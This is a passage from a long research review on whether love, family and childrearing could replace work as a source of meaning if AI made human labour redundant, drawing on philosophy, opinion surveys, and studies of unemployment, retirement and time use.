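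Enjoyment needs no justification, and no machine can make it pointless for you to enjoy your child's company. But enjoyment is no special reason to choose family life, since people also enjoy games and travel, which technology would keep improving. In the most extreme future Bostrom speculates about, people could adjust their own brains to produce whatever pleasure they liked.

So if families remained at the centre of life under deep redundancy, it would have to be mainly because of who the other person is. That is a solid reason for a couple who have spent twenty years together, but a weaker one for people who have not yet met a partner, whose choices decide how many families there will be.

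### The loss of needed work

Lederman doubts that love and pleasure would make up for everything. He grew up thinking of discovery as one of the best things a life could contain, and at first feared losing it. He now thinks that a discovery matters for what it brings about, and that being first matters little. If an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he still relieved a great deal of suffering.

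He is more concerned about the loss of service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks nurses, teachers and lawyers have better lives because they do this work, and that nobody could do it if machines met every important need. On Lederman's reading, Karl Marx went further in his 1844 notebooks, claiming that people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need. If Marx was right, family life could not make up for the loss of work that others need.

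Lederman disagrees, saying that pessimists forget how bad most jobs are. He cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who gave up looking for bearable work, cycled to Tibet and back, and in 2021 wrote a viral post in praise of "lying flat". He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's disease and hunger because it leaves you with nobody to save. He thinks a world without needed work could be better overall than ours. It would still contain love of family and friends, and art better than any human could make. People could also work on their own characters and take on what he calls artificial projects, such as running a marathon, with obstacles they choose themselves.

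Lederman compares the grief that remains to the death of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. The villages have words for every stage in the life of a chestnut, which date from when chestnuts were a staple food. The young no longer use these words. The old are sad about this, even though they do not want to go back to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects his own generation of professionals to feel the same way about work. Their parents taught them to be proud of meeting real needs, and they would not know how to be proud of a life devoted to family, friends and games, however good it was.

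This finding counts against a quick turn towards the family. People who learned about success only from jobs can love their children and still feel that they have failed. Lederman thinks the next generation will not have this problem.

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Many philosophers have answered worries about automation by listing other sources of meaning, including families, hobbies and clubs. Scripter accepts that these exist, but replies that what gives a person's life meaning grows out of that person's history, so a source that is rich in general can be out of reach for someone whose life took a different shape. For example, a childless 55-year-old surveyor who loses their work cannot turn to grandchildren for meaning instead. Scripter is writing about a transitional period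 in which some people have lost their work and many others still have it, so his argument has less force for people who grow up after work has gone.

### Achievement

People get achievement from work, among other things, and they might hope to get it from raising children instead. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe how machines can take achievement away. They begin with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that he would no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm name four things that affect how great an achievement is: the value of the result, how far it came from the person's own actions rather than luck, how much effort, time or attention they put in, and whether they acted voluntarily.

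In their view, automation mainly damages the first three. This is obvious when a machine takes a whole job, but it can also happen to people who keep theirs. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has no say in the planning, and a technician who maintains the machines plays a supporting role, like the road crew at a concert. Designers who give machines their instructions lose least, but there are few of them. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that this could mean either that automation opens gaps where people used to achieve something or that it leaves people with less achievement overall. Gaps do not prove an overall loss, because people may achieve more elsewhere.

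Raising a child seems like a good source of purpose. The result is valuable, parents contribute a lot to it, it takes them years of effort, and most choose it. Under shallow redundancy, where machines replace only paid work, all this remains true, and people with more time could do it better. If a machine could perfectly substitute for a parent, parents would contribute less and put in less effort, unless they chose to do things themselves.

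But doing it by hand may not bring the achievement back. Danaher and Nyholm say that effort or sacrifice adds to an achievement only if it isn't arbitrary, so making a task harder for no reason earns no extra praise. Bostrom is less worried about this, because golfers still get something out of using a club even though they could pick the ball up and drop it in the hole. Lederman, following the philosopher Bernard Suits, says the same about marathons. Childrearing does not fit this model well, because a golfer's handicap affects only the golfer. If refusing the machine's help made a child's life worse, the parent would be sacrificing the child's good for the sake of the challenge. Bostrom also suggests, as the Astral Codex Ten review mentions, "utopia-free zones", where people could climb mountains with no rescue available. Adults could agree to that risk, but a baby born in such a zone would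 face it without having agreed.

Parents who want to feel that they have achieved something therefore need their child to be better off with them, or at least no worse off. If so, their choice to raise the child themselves instead of leaving it to AI isn't arbitrary.

### More meaning than people can use

The American economist Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, predicts "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time". He thinks AI will force people to rebuild every human institution, from think tanks to governments, and that this will be the most ambitious task humanity has ever taken on. He expects it to take less than the 40 years Americans needed to make the best use of electricity, but thinks people who talk of a year or two are badly wrong. He does not expect mass unemployment, because many jobs will still need humans, and he sees large new sectors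 in gathering data for AI systems and running experiments.

Cowen argues that people work harder during this period because the reward for it has gone up. An eighteen-year-old who puts off learning to use AI until twenty-three will be five years behind. He thinks AI will eventually bring more leisure, but at 64 he doubts that he will live to see it unless AI also lengthens his life. He expects people to work intensely for years and then have a long period of rest, in which they might pick up a flute, pet a sheep or visit their grandchildren.

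If Cowen is right, the timing would be bad for family life. The busiest years would come in people's twenties and thirties, when most parents have their children, and the leisure would come later. People who had been too busy to have children would have no children or grandchildren to spend it with. Longer lives and better fertility medicine might ease this problem, but only if people could still have children after the busy years.

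He mainly challenges the forecast's assumption that people will stop working, and his talk covers less of what would happen if they did. He seems to use "meaning" to refer to drama and high stakes, and many people could have plenty of both while neglecting their families. His examples also come largely from people close to AI, including himself and his audience. He admits that many well-paid professionals who have always followed the rules will do worse. A call-centre worker who loses her job may find the rebuilding dramatic but have no part in it.

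Chapman (2026), who writes the newsletter Meaningness, is optimistic about the world that Cowen considers distant. *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (a sudden turn that averts disaster) asks what would matter to people if superintelligence arrived and things went surprisingly well. Chapman thinks little meaning would disappear and people might find life much more meaningful than now. He argues that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. He doesn't fear that people with nothing left to hope for would have no reason to do anything, because he thinks hope distracts people from what is meaningful in the present.

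Chapman disagrees with Lederman about how much there is to lose. He thinks work is meaningful only for a minority, while many others enjoy their coworkers' company but find the work tedious. After a eucatastrophe they could have company without the tedium, perhaps in a much improved version of village life, which he calls a natural way for humans to live. He acknowledges that village life can seem constricted and repetitive, which is close to Collier's objection to communities built on personal ties. Lederman's grief and Chapman's confidence may both be justified, since Lederman, as a philosophy professor, probably belongs to the minority who find work meaningful. Surveys can help estimate how large that minority is.

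### From what is worth doing to what people do

All these arguments are about value, and philosophers have not agreed on a theory of it. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's account, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, so a parent whose efforts made no difference would fall short. Bostrom's own theory allows a life to be meaningful through loving and appreciating what is good, so the same parent could have a very meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory against its rivals, or explain how to weigh the pleasures of utopia against a lack of meaning, which people would need to know before deciding that the pleasures were worth the loss.

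Even a settled theory would not predict how people behave. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom asks how people much like Bostrom would want to live, although people in that future will probably have different values. Hanson notes that Bostrom says little about honour or about having vast numbers of descendants. People who want descendants have a reason to have children that machines would not remove, but not necessarily a reason to spend much time with them. A society of such people might have a high birth rate and leave the childcare to robots.

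Philosophical argument can identify which motives a given kind of automation would remove, but how much changes depends on how many people act on those motives. If parents look after their children mainly because somebody has to, a perfect substitute would lead many of them to stop. It might make little difference if they do it because the children are theirs. Go and chess show how hard this is to predict. Lee Sedol gave up Go because a machine could beat him, whereas chess, as Lederman points out, has never been more popular, more than twenty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov.

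## What people say gives their lives meaning

When pollsters ask people in rich countries to say in their own words what makes their lives meaningful, family comes up most often. The widest evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, a survey of 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies in early 2021. In 16 of them, Pew asked, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" Americans got a longer version that also asked what kept them going. Coders sorted the answers into 20 topics, and family was the most common in 14 of the 17 places. The most common topic was health in Spain, material well-being in South Korea, and the society people lived in in Taiwan.

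Work was among the top three topics in most places. The share who mentioned it ranged from 6 per cent in South Korea to 43 per cent in Italy, where as many people mentioned family. In the US, about a third as many people mentioned work as family. Rankings are safer to compare than percentages, because at least half of South Koreans and Japanese named only one topic, and 23 per cent of Americans gave no real answer, compared with 1 per cent of Spaniards.

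According to the chapter on relationships in Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, 38 per cent of people in the median country mentioned family as a source of meaning and 4 per cent mentioned a spouse or partner, though some who said "my family" surely meant a spouse too. In most places, people aged 30 to 49, who are the most likely to have children at home, were also the most likely to mention family. In Australia 70 per cent of that age group did, compared with fewer than half of both people under 30 and people over 64.

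### Two answers from the same pollster

Two years later, Pew seemed to find the opposite. In April 2023 it asked 5,073 US adults what people need for a fulfilling life. Pew Research Center's *Public Has Mixed Views on the Modern American Family* (2023) reports that 71 per cent said a job or career they enjoy is extremely or very important, and 61 per cent said the same of close friends. Only 26 per cent said it of having children and 23 per cent of being married, about the same as for having a lot of money (24 per cent). Even among parents, 31 per cent said it of having children.

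Americans still put family first. In another Pew survey published that year, 73 per cent rated time with family as one of the most important things to them personally, and no more than a third said so of any of the eight other items, according to The Express' *Regardless of party, most Americans value family time above all else* (2023). Family also led in both of the 2017 Pew surveys that Gibson describes for Lifeway Research, one with open answers and one with a fixed list, so the difference does not come from letting people answer in their own words.

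The main difference is that the fulfilling-life question concerned people in general, as the think tank AEI points out, rather than the respondent's own life. A mother can regard her children as the best thing in her life and still think her childless sister lives well. The question also concerned what a good life requires, which is a much higher bar than what someone finds meaningful.

The items were not equivalent either. Pew asked about having a job people enjoy but only about being married, which includes unhappy marriages. "Time with family", in the other survey, includes parents and siblings, so single people can value it too. The Survey Center on American Life (2021) asked about a romantic relationship instead of marriage, and 35 per cent of Americans called it essential to a fulfilling life, still well below the 56 per cent who said so of an enjoyable job. Twenty-seven per cent said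 the same of raising children.

A more recent study gets around the problem by asking people to judge whole lives. Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, surveyed 7,975 US adults aged 25 to 45 online in June and July 2026. They showed people short profiles of invented lives, varying the person's relationship, children, career, finances and home ownership at random to estimate how much each one added to how satisfying the life seemed. Among never-married people aged 25 to 34 without children, a fulfilling relationship, a fulfilling career, ample money and a home each counted for much more than children did. Without a fulfilling relationship, children made a life seem less satisfying.

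Young single people value a relationship highly when researchers describe it as a good one, as they would a job, but they do not place the same value on having children. Most wanted to marry at some point, but few felt any urgency, and many found dating exhausting. These findings support the forecast's claim about romance more than its claim about childrearing.

### How many people work for more than money

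*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) makes it easier to check Chapman's view that work is meaningful only for a minority. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Workers rated how important various features of work were to them. Jacobs grouped eight of these features under four headings (pay and benefits; purpose, learning and contributing to society; belonging and meeting people; and status) and classified workers by the heading they rated highest.

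Of the 6,224 workers Jacobs could classify, 33 per cent were "intrinsic", meaning they put purpose, learning and contribution first. Another 26 per cent cared most about pay, 23 per cent about community and 17 per cent about status. In the US the largest group, 38 per cent, cared most about pay. Chapman seems roughly right about the numbers, but the people who find work meaningful are not mainly professors and other professionals. The intrinsic share was 38 per cent among professionals and 31 per cent among service and sales workers, and it barely changed with income.

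These shares depend partly on how Jacobs broke ties. About a third of the classified workers gave two or three headings the same top score, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those headings fewer workers had rated that highly. A worker who gave full marks to both pay and purpose therefore counted as intrinsic. The label means that purpose mattered at least as much as anything else about the job, not that the worker would do it unpaid.

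Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit, offering amounts from 60 to 120 per cent of their salary in ten-point steps. A slight majority would quit for 80 per cent or less and about three quarters for 100 per cent or less, but a fifth would stay even at 120 per cent. The median was 80 per cent among workers who cared most about pay. Among those who get purpose from their work it was 90 per cent, so most of them would give up their jobs for slightly less than they earn now.

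What they would do next varied a great deal. Jacobs asked how people would spend their time if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job:

| What the worker values most | Most common plan |
|---|---|
| Pay | Leisure or travel (79 per cent) |
| Purpose | Volunteering or caregiving (57 per cent) |
| Community | Volunteering or caregiving (51 per cent) |
| Status | Another job, a business or similar work (55 per cent) |

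Jacobs counts caregiving together with volunteering, so it is unclear how many of these people had their own children in mind. Many in the status group would quit for little money because they expect to compete in another job, which might be impossible after a takeoff.

Jacobs asked workers how likely AI was to replace their job within ten years. Forty per cent of white-collar workers and 29 per cent of manual and service workers thought it at least somewhat likely. The amount workers would accept to leave their job was lower by two to four percentage points of salary with each standard deviation of perceived threat. The drop was steeper for people who valued purpose or community than for those who valued pay. Threatened workers may be detaching themselves from jobs they expect to lose, or pessimists may both fear AI more and settle for less. Jacobs cannot separate these explanations with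 the data. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were also gloomier about politics, especially if they valued their work for more than the pay.

### Imagining a world without jobs

Americans asked to imagine the end of paid work mostly dislike the idea. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose Research poll that asked 12,000 Americans to picture robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Respondents strongly supported the idea that jobs give people dignity and purpose. Young people and non-voters were the keenest on being free to pursue their interests, but even among them fewer than 30 per cent saw it as a good thing. Most groups preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income.

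Blue Rose Research found a similar preference in March 2026, when it asked 6,594 people how the government should protect Americans from losing jobs to AI. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 54 per cent chose creating jobs and 17 per cent chose direct income support. ITIF, a technology think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this research exists to find messages that help Democrats, and its last slides do rank campaign videos by how much they increase Democratic support. The wording is a more specific problem, because the jobs were "good-paying" while the money was only enough for people to "meet their basic needs", so some respondents may have chosen jobs for the larger income.

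A survey without those adjectives found a narrower gap. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that, of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, 52 per cent preferred a world of guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one of guaranteed income. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, thinks people trust work to get them ahead more than they trust an AI economy to provide a stable income. If she is right, part of the attachment to jobs is distrust of whoever would be paying the income, and it could weaken if the payments proved reliable.

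*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) asked Americans in May 2026 to choose between two predictions about AI. Sixty-four per cent agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 per cent that it would help people find more purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. The wording could have influenced their answers, since one option spoke of "replacing" people in "most tasks" and the other of "freeing" them from "routine tasks". Sixty-nine per cent also expected AI to weaken bonds between people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone would turn to each other once they no longer had work.

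For *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, the polling firm Change Research asked voters in April 2026 what people should do to earn a living and feel they have a purpose if AI keeps taking over work. Nearly 1,000 wrote their own answers. The most common theme was human connection and care, but most of the published answers on that theme are about jobs such as nursing, teaching and therapy. None of the themes the firm lists is about marrying or raising one's own children. The question mentioned earning a living, which steered people towards jobs. Still, these voters' picture of the future is closer to Imas's relational sector than to Altman's return to the family.

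### Life stories

Life-story interviews avoid the fixed lists and hypothetical futures of polls. In the late 1930s the Federal Writers' Project, a Roosevelt administration scheme for unemployed writers, interviewed thousands of mostly elderly Americans about their lives. Collier describes a 2025 analysis of these interviews which found, to its authors' surprise, that work featured as prominently as family and community. This was equally true of men and women and held across regions and races. People talked about pride in doing a job well, the skills they had learned and recognition from bosses and colleagues, and few needed their job to be a calling.

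Work had filled most of these people's waking hours for decades, so it would take up much of their stories even if they had loved their families more than their jobs. They were also speaking during the Depression, when jobs were scarce, and their interviewers were unemployed writers. But if work had been only a way to pay for family life, they would have had little reason to dwell on their skill at it.

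The anthropologist Claudia Strauss studied American workers going back to their jobs after the COVID-19 lockdowns. According to Collier, none of them lived to work. They liked shorter hours and wanted time with their families, but most were very relieved to return. A Las Vegas bartender who had been living on unemployment benefits told a reporter, "We want to feel useful." A woman who worked at a visitor centre in Michigan said she had finished all the projects at her house, "so what else is there to do?"

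Her question seems to count heavily against the forecast, but lockdown was an unusual kind of free time. Restaurants, clubs and many schools had closed, and people were under orders to stay away from their friends. A study of people who went back would also miss anyone who found they preferred life at home and could afford to stay there.

### Why today's answers may mislead

Across these surveys, Americans tend to put family first when asked about their own lives and jobs first when asked about people in general. Verasight's *For most working Americans, their job is among the most important parts* surveyed 1,000 US adults in March 2026. It found that 36 per cent counted their job among the most important parts of their life, or about half of those who had one. By comparison, 73 per cent said this of family time, and 71 per cent thought an enjoyable job highly important for people's lives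 in general. The norm that able adults should have a job probably influences answers about people in general more than answers about one's own life. If that norm faded after a takeoff, answers about people in general would change first.

Jacobs's theory of why people stay in their jobs suggests that the personal answers would change too. It gives the income that would persuade someone to stop working as

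T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

where M is the person's pay, N_W is the value of everything else the job gives them, N_NW is the value of the same things outside work, and α is how much an extra dollar matters to them. Suppose a woman earns $40,000, and the company, purpose and standing she gets from her job are worth $12,000 a year to her. Outside work she could find only $4,000 worth, since her friends are busy all day. She would need $48,000 to quit. If everybody stopped working, her friends would be free and life outside might offer $12,000 worth as well, so $40,000 would be enough. People answering a survey today have only the first situation to go on.

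The change could also make life outside work less attractive, because free time would no longer set anyone apart. Collier thinks people can live well without jobs but not without some way to earn their peers' respect. If so, what people said they valued would depend on what a post-work society respected, which nobody answering a survey now knows.

Stated values can shift quickly even without such an upheaval. Between 2017 and 2021 the share of Americans who mentioned a spouse or partner as a source of meaning fell from 20 to 9 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Where Americans find meaning in life has changed*. Among married Americans it fell from 31 to 13 per cent. Mentions of jobs fell too, from 24 to 17 per cent, which Pew thinks may reflect the pandemic.

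How much people value having children may depend as much on experience as on circumstances. In the study by Kearney and colleagues, parents who had been married thought that children made a life more satisfying, while young childless adults did not. The people who most wanted children may have been the ones who had them, or having children may have changed their minds. If having children changed their minds, young people without children are underestimating how much they would value them. More free time would not correct this, because they would only find out by having a child.

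## Studies of people who have stopped working

While surveys about a post-work future can only ask people to guess how they would live, millions of people already live without a job, and researchers have measured how they feel and what they do all day. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), by Chan, Bales and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, reviews this research to see what it implies for a future with advanced AI. It covers the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners, stay-at-home mothers and people who live on a partner's income, as well as the Gulf states, where most citizens with jobs used to work for the government. It leaves out basic income trials because participants generally still work or need to. Chan and colleagues chose studies by judgement rather than by a fixed search rule, giving priority to natural experiments and studies that follow the same people for years.

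Studies of people who have stopped working conclude that people can live well without a paid job but often do not. How well they live depends a great deal on whether they chose to stop, and also on what else they do and what other people think of them.

### What a job gives besides pay

In 1981 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that people take jobs for the money but also get five other things from them: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. She called these the latent benefits of work, and thought that losing them was the main reason unemployed people suffer. David Fryer, another psychologist, replied in 1986 that the main reason was lost income, because people who cannot pay next month's rent cannot plan ahead and feel they have lost control of their lives.

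If Jahoda is right, sharing the gains from AI would not prevent most of the harm of losing work, and the forecast about romance and childrearing implies that family life could prevent the rest. Chan and colleagues think the evidence supports both accounts. They cite a study of unemployed Australians in which money worries best predicted wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study measured people only once, so it can't rule out that distress made their days feel shapeless, rather than the reverse.

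Small children give a parent's day structure, but raising them brings status only if other people respect parenting. Stevenson therefore thinks societies would have to give family roles more recognition.

In European surveys, unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family than workers do, and in some cases they are more likely to be among the most sociable. This is surprising, because people often name the company of others as one of the best things about a job. When unemployed people drop out of clubs and outings, the cause seems to be mostly a lack of money. They also tend to mix with other people who have no job, perhaps to avoid being looked down on.

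### Losing a job

Researchers distinguish evaluative wellbeing, which is how people judge their lives as a whole, from affective wellbeing, which is how they feel from day to day. When people lose a job, their evaluative wellbeing falls, and it falls further the longer they are out of work. Lost income explains only part of the fall. Their affective wellbeing often changes little, because they replace hours of work, which many people do not enjoy, with leisure.

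Losing a job can make someone less satisfied with his life without making his average day worse. Suppose a worker rates an hour at work 4 out of 10 and an hour of leisure 7. With eight waking hours of each, his day averages 5.5. After he loses his job, he worries about money and rates an hour of leisure only 5.5, but he now has sixteen of them, so his average is the same. When someone asks how his life is going, he still says it is going badly. Lederman expects much the same of professionals who learned to be proud only of their work.

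Job loss also raises the risk of death. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) compared 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002 with a much larger group whose workplaces stayed open, weighted to resemble the first group in health, work history and other respects before the closures. Men who lost their jobs were 84 per cent more likely to die in the year of the closure. Their extra risk averaged 36 per cent over the first four years after it and 10 per cent over twenty. (In the journal version that Chan and colleagues cite, the first and last figures are 79 and 11 per cent.) The men died more often from circulatory disease, suicide, traffic accidents and alcohol-related illness, but not from cancer.

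These percentages sound large because few men of working age die in any given year. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015), a Dutch study of older male workers, found that a sudden firm closure raised the absolute chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, or six extra deaths per thousand men.

The harm occurs even in Denmark, which has a strong welfare state, so a safety net does not prevent all of it. It does seem to prevent some. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, though attitudes to work also differ between the two places. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide. This supports Fryer, at least for the worst outcomes.

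The harm can also outlast the unemployment. In one German study, people were still less satisfied with their lives five years after finding a new job, although an American study using the same methods found no such lasting effect. AI could do more lasting harm than a recession, because employers hire again after a recession, whereas an occupation that machines have taken over may never come back.

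### Choosing to stop

In American surveys, more than 90 per cent of retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 per cent, fell and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and rose steadily for about 5 per cent, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy jobs. No group had a lasting decline, but the study included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring.

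Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they had no choice but to retire, because they fell ill, lost their job or had to look after someone. They are in worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even after researchers allow for differences in earlier health and income. People who retire because they want more time with their family do not show the same steep decline. So the effect of leaving work for family reasons depends on whether the person chose to leave.

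On average, retirement slightly reduces people's sense of purpose, but people who leave poorly paid or physically hard jobs with little control often feel more purpose afterwards. People with more prestigious careers may lose more. *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (Hills, 2026) cites a Chinese study of more than 3,000 retirees in which former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers. Those who stayed socially active fared better. Hills, a former president of *The Washington Post*, thinks AI will affect people in prestigious careers first.

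Economists have compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to retire at different ages, and found that early retirement lowers scores on tests of memory and reasoning, a decline people may not notice in themselves. Later studies found the same within the US and the UK, and the decline is worse for men.

Lottery winners can stop working at any age, but Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 per cent of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in today's money. Invested at 4 per cent, that would bring in about $16,000 a year, which few people could live on, so it is unsurprising that most winners kept their jobs. The American evidence is stronger because, in one study, the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, which at the same rate would bring in about $208,000 a year before tax.

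This is hard to reconcile with Jacobs's survey, in which most workers said they would quit for a guaranteed income below their salary. People may overestimate how much they want to leave. Winners could also keep their jobs and work less, an option Jacobs did not offer. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. Over their lives, winners spend about 11 per cent of the money on extra leisure, so someone with a $400,000 prize and a $40,000 salary would take about a year off in total. That leaves more time for a family, but hardly enough for family life to replace work.

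In a study of mothers that Chan and colleagues describe, how well the mothers were doing depended mostly on whether their work situation matched their wishes. Mothers who were at home but wanted a job did worst, even compared with those who worked only because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home. If a takeoff left no jobs, everyone who wanted one would be in the same position as the mothers who did worst.

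### Volunteering and grandchildren

Other activities can provide some of what a job does. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people who volunteered for as little as one hour a week had better health, more purpose and greater life satisfaction. The gains beyond two hours were small, and the benefits were larger for people who felt appreciated. Healthier and happier people are also more likely to volunteer, so part of the difference probably existed before they started.

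Many of Jacobs's workers planned to volunteer or care for others if they could no longer do their jobs, but few people without jobs seem to volunteer much. American adults with no job and no children at home spend about ten minutes a day volunteering. Many of them are old or ill and would not have given the same answers as Jacobs's workers, but the gap is wide enough to make such plans look optimistic.

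Caring for grandchildren is the closest existing example of people turning to childrearing after a career. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health. Those who are a child's main carers are often more stressed and less happy, and in both American and Chinese studies the strain is greater for grandfathers than for grandmothers. Grandparents often take over because of a family crisis such as illness or death, so childcare may not be the only cause of their stress. Still, the pattern fits evidence that retirees do well when they can decide how much to take on.

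### Living on a partner's income

People without jobs who live on a partner's earnings already have a kind of post-work life centred on love and children. This can suit those who want it, but it makes them dependent. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that women who are unhappy in their marriages are more likely to leave if they have jobs, while satisfied women are no more likely to leave if they work. Husbands' decisions to leave did not depend on whether their wives worked. Married men are more distressed when they rely entirely on their wives' income than when both spouses earn about the same.

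The financial harm of depending on a spouse is clearest when a marriage ends late in life. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent. Many of the women gave up years of paid work to raise children, which lowers their earnings even if they have a job when they divorce.

A payment to every adult after a takeoff would protect people from this, since neither partner would need the other's money. It might also end some relationships that now last because one partner cannot afford to leave. The share of adults in couples could then fall while the remaining couples became happier, so two of the three measures of how central family life is would move in opposite directions. Both partners would, however, depend on whoever made the payments, much as Gulf citizens have depended on their governments.

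### The norm to work

Unemployed people and retirees may have the same amount of free time, but others treat them differently. Most societies expect able adults to have a job, but excuse those old enough to retire. Researchers call this expectation the norm to work. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment harms wellbeing more in countries where the norm is stronger.

The best evidence comes from people who go straight from unemployment into retirement. Their money and the way they spend their time stay about the same, but they are no longer unemployed. In a German study that Chan and colleagues cite, their life satisfaction rose significantly. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed their country's early retirement age, although they did not receive significantly more from the state or become more socially active.

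The norm is the most likely explanation because so little else changes, but it may also help that people who retire can stop applying for jobs and getting rejections. Both studies come from Europe, and money might matter more in countries with weaker safety nets, such as the US.

The norm affects men more. Across many studies, men suffer more than women when they lose their jobs, and Chan and colleagues suggest this is partly because men learn less about how to find meaning in roles such as caregiving. A German study found that having a partner reduced the harm of job loss for women but increased it for men. This counts somewhat against the forecast, because romantic love was available to these men and did not make up for losing their jobs. Perhaps they felt they were failing as providers. If so, the effect could fade once nobody expected men to earn.

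### Where the freed hours go

Time diaries can partly test the claim that people would turn to their families. The best test so far comes from the US recession that began in 2007. *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) used diaries in which 76,203 Americans aged 18 to 65 had each recorded a single day between 2003 and 2010. Average paid work fell by about two hours a week in the recession.

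A simple comparison of the years before and after suggests that 80 per cent of the lost hours went to leisure. But leisure had already been increasing before the recession, so the comparison credits the recession with a change that was under way. The researchers therefore compared states where paid work fell a lot with states where it fell less. They estimated that for every ten hours of lost work, people spent about:

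- three more hours on housework, shopping, repairs and caring for other adults
- half an hour more on childcare
- five more hours on leisure, of which more than three went to sleep and television

Most of the remaining lost work hours went to education, health care and civic activities. Time spent socialising with partners, relatives and friends did not rise significantly. Women put more of the lost hours than men into cooking, cleaning and sleep.

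The childcare estimate varied by period. Childcare took up 7 to 8 per cent of lost work hours in the two later periods the researchers examined, but in the earliest, from 2003 to 2006, it fell slightly when work did. The published version, *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), still lists childcare among the activities that increased significantly. The rise was noticeable relative to the small amount of time the average adult spends on childcare. The researchers estimate that a 10 per cent fall in paid work raised childcare time by 3.7 per cent and leisure by only 1.5 per cent.

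Most adults have no young children, so averages like these don't show how parents spend their time. In 2025, interviewers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) asked roughly 6,100 people what they had done the day before. The table gives average hours a day, including weekends, for adults who live with a child under six.

| | Men with a job | Men without | Women with a job | Women without |
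|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for children at home | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Housework, cooking and similar | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Leisure and sport | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Sleep | 8.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 9.3 |

Employed men in these households worked an average of 5.7 hours a day, including weekends, and employed women worked 4.8. Men without jobs spent over an hour a day more on childcare than employed men, equal to about a fifth of employed men's working time. Women without jobs spent nearly an hour and a half more than employed women, equal to about 30 per cent of employed women's working time. The men's extra leisure was nearly twice their extra childcare. The figures cover only childcare as a main activity, so they leave out the hours when a parent cooks or watches television with a child nearby. They also do not show that losing a job caused the difference, since many women leave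 work because they want to look after a small child.

These figures may explain why childcare rose so little in the recession. In a separate sample of Americans aged 25 to 54, about a fifth lived with a child of five or under. If those parents put a quarter of their freed hours into childcare and everyone else put in almost none, childcare would take up about 5 per cent of all freed hours, close to what Aguiar and colleagues found. Free time can lead parents to spend more hours on their children, but its effect on a whole society depends on how many people are parents.

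Adults with no job and no children at home have the most free time. In 2025 they spent 7.3 hours a day on leisure, compared with 4.5 for employed adults without children at home. They spent two of the extra hours watching television and only about nine minutes socialising.

Retirees are in some ways the best model of a post-work society, because they usually have an income, their friends are free during the day, and nobody expects them to have a job. Yet their free time has not made them noticeably more sociable. Americans aged 65 to 74 spent 33 minutes a day socialising, two minutes less than people aged 35 to 44, who have the least leisure of any age group. The older group had three more hours of leisure a day and spent almost two and a half of them watching television. Poor health and the death of friends and spouses keep some older people at home, and the survey counts a couple watching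 television together as watching television, not socialising.

Young people show a sharper difference between the sexes. *How NEETs spend their time* (O'Rourke, 2026) found that among Americans aged 16 to 24 who were not in school, work or training, women spent 3.5 hours a day on housework, errands and caring for others, and men spent 1.9. Including time spent minding a child while doing something else raises the totals to 5.7 hours for the women and 2.6 for the men. The men spent 7.8 hours a day on leisure, including about two hours more gaming than the women. They also spent 7.8 hours a day alone, compared with 4.6 for the women and 5.6 for young men who were working or studying. Life without a job already centres on children for many of the women, but not for most of the men.

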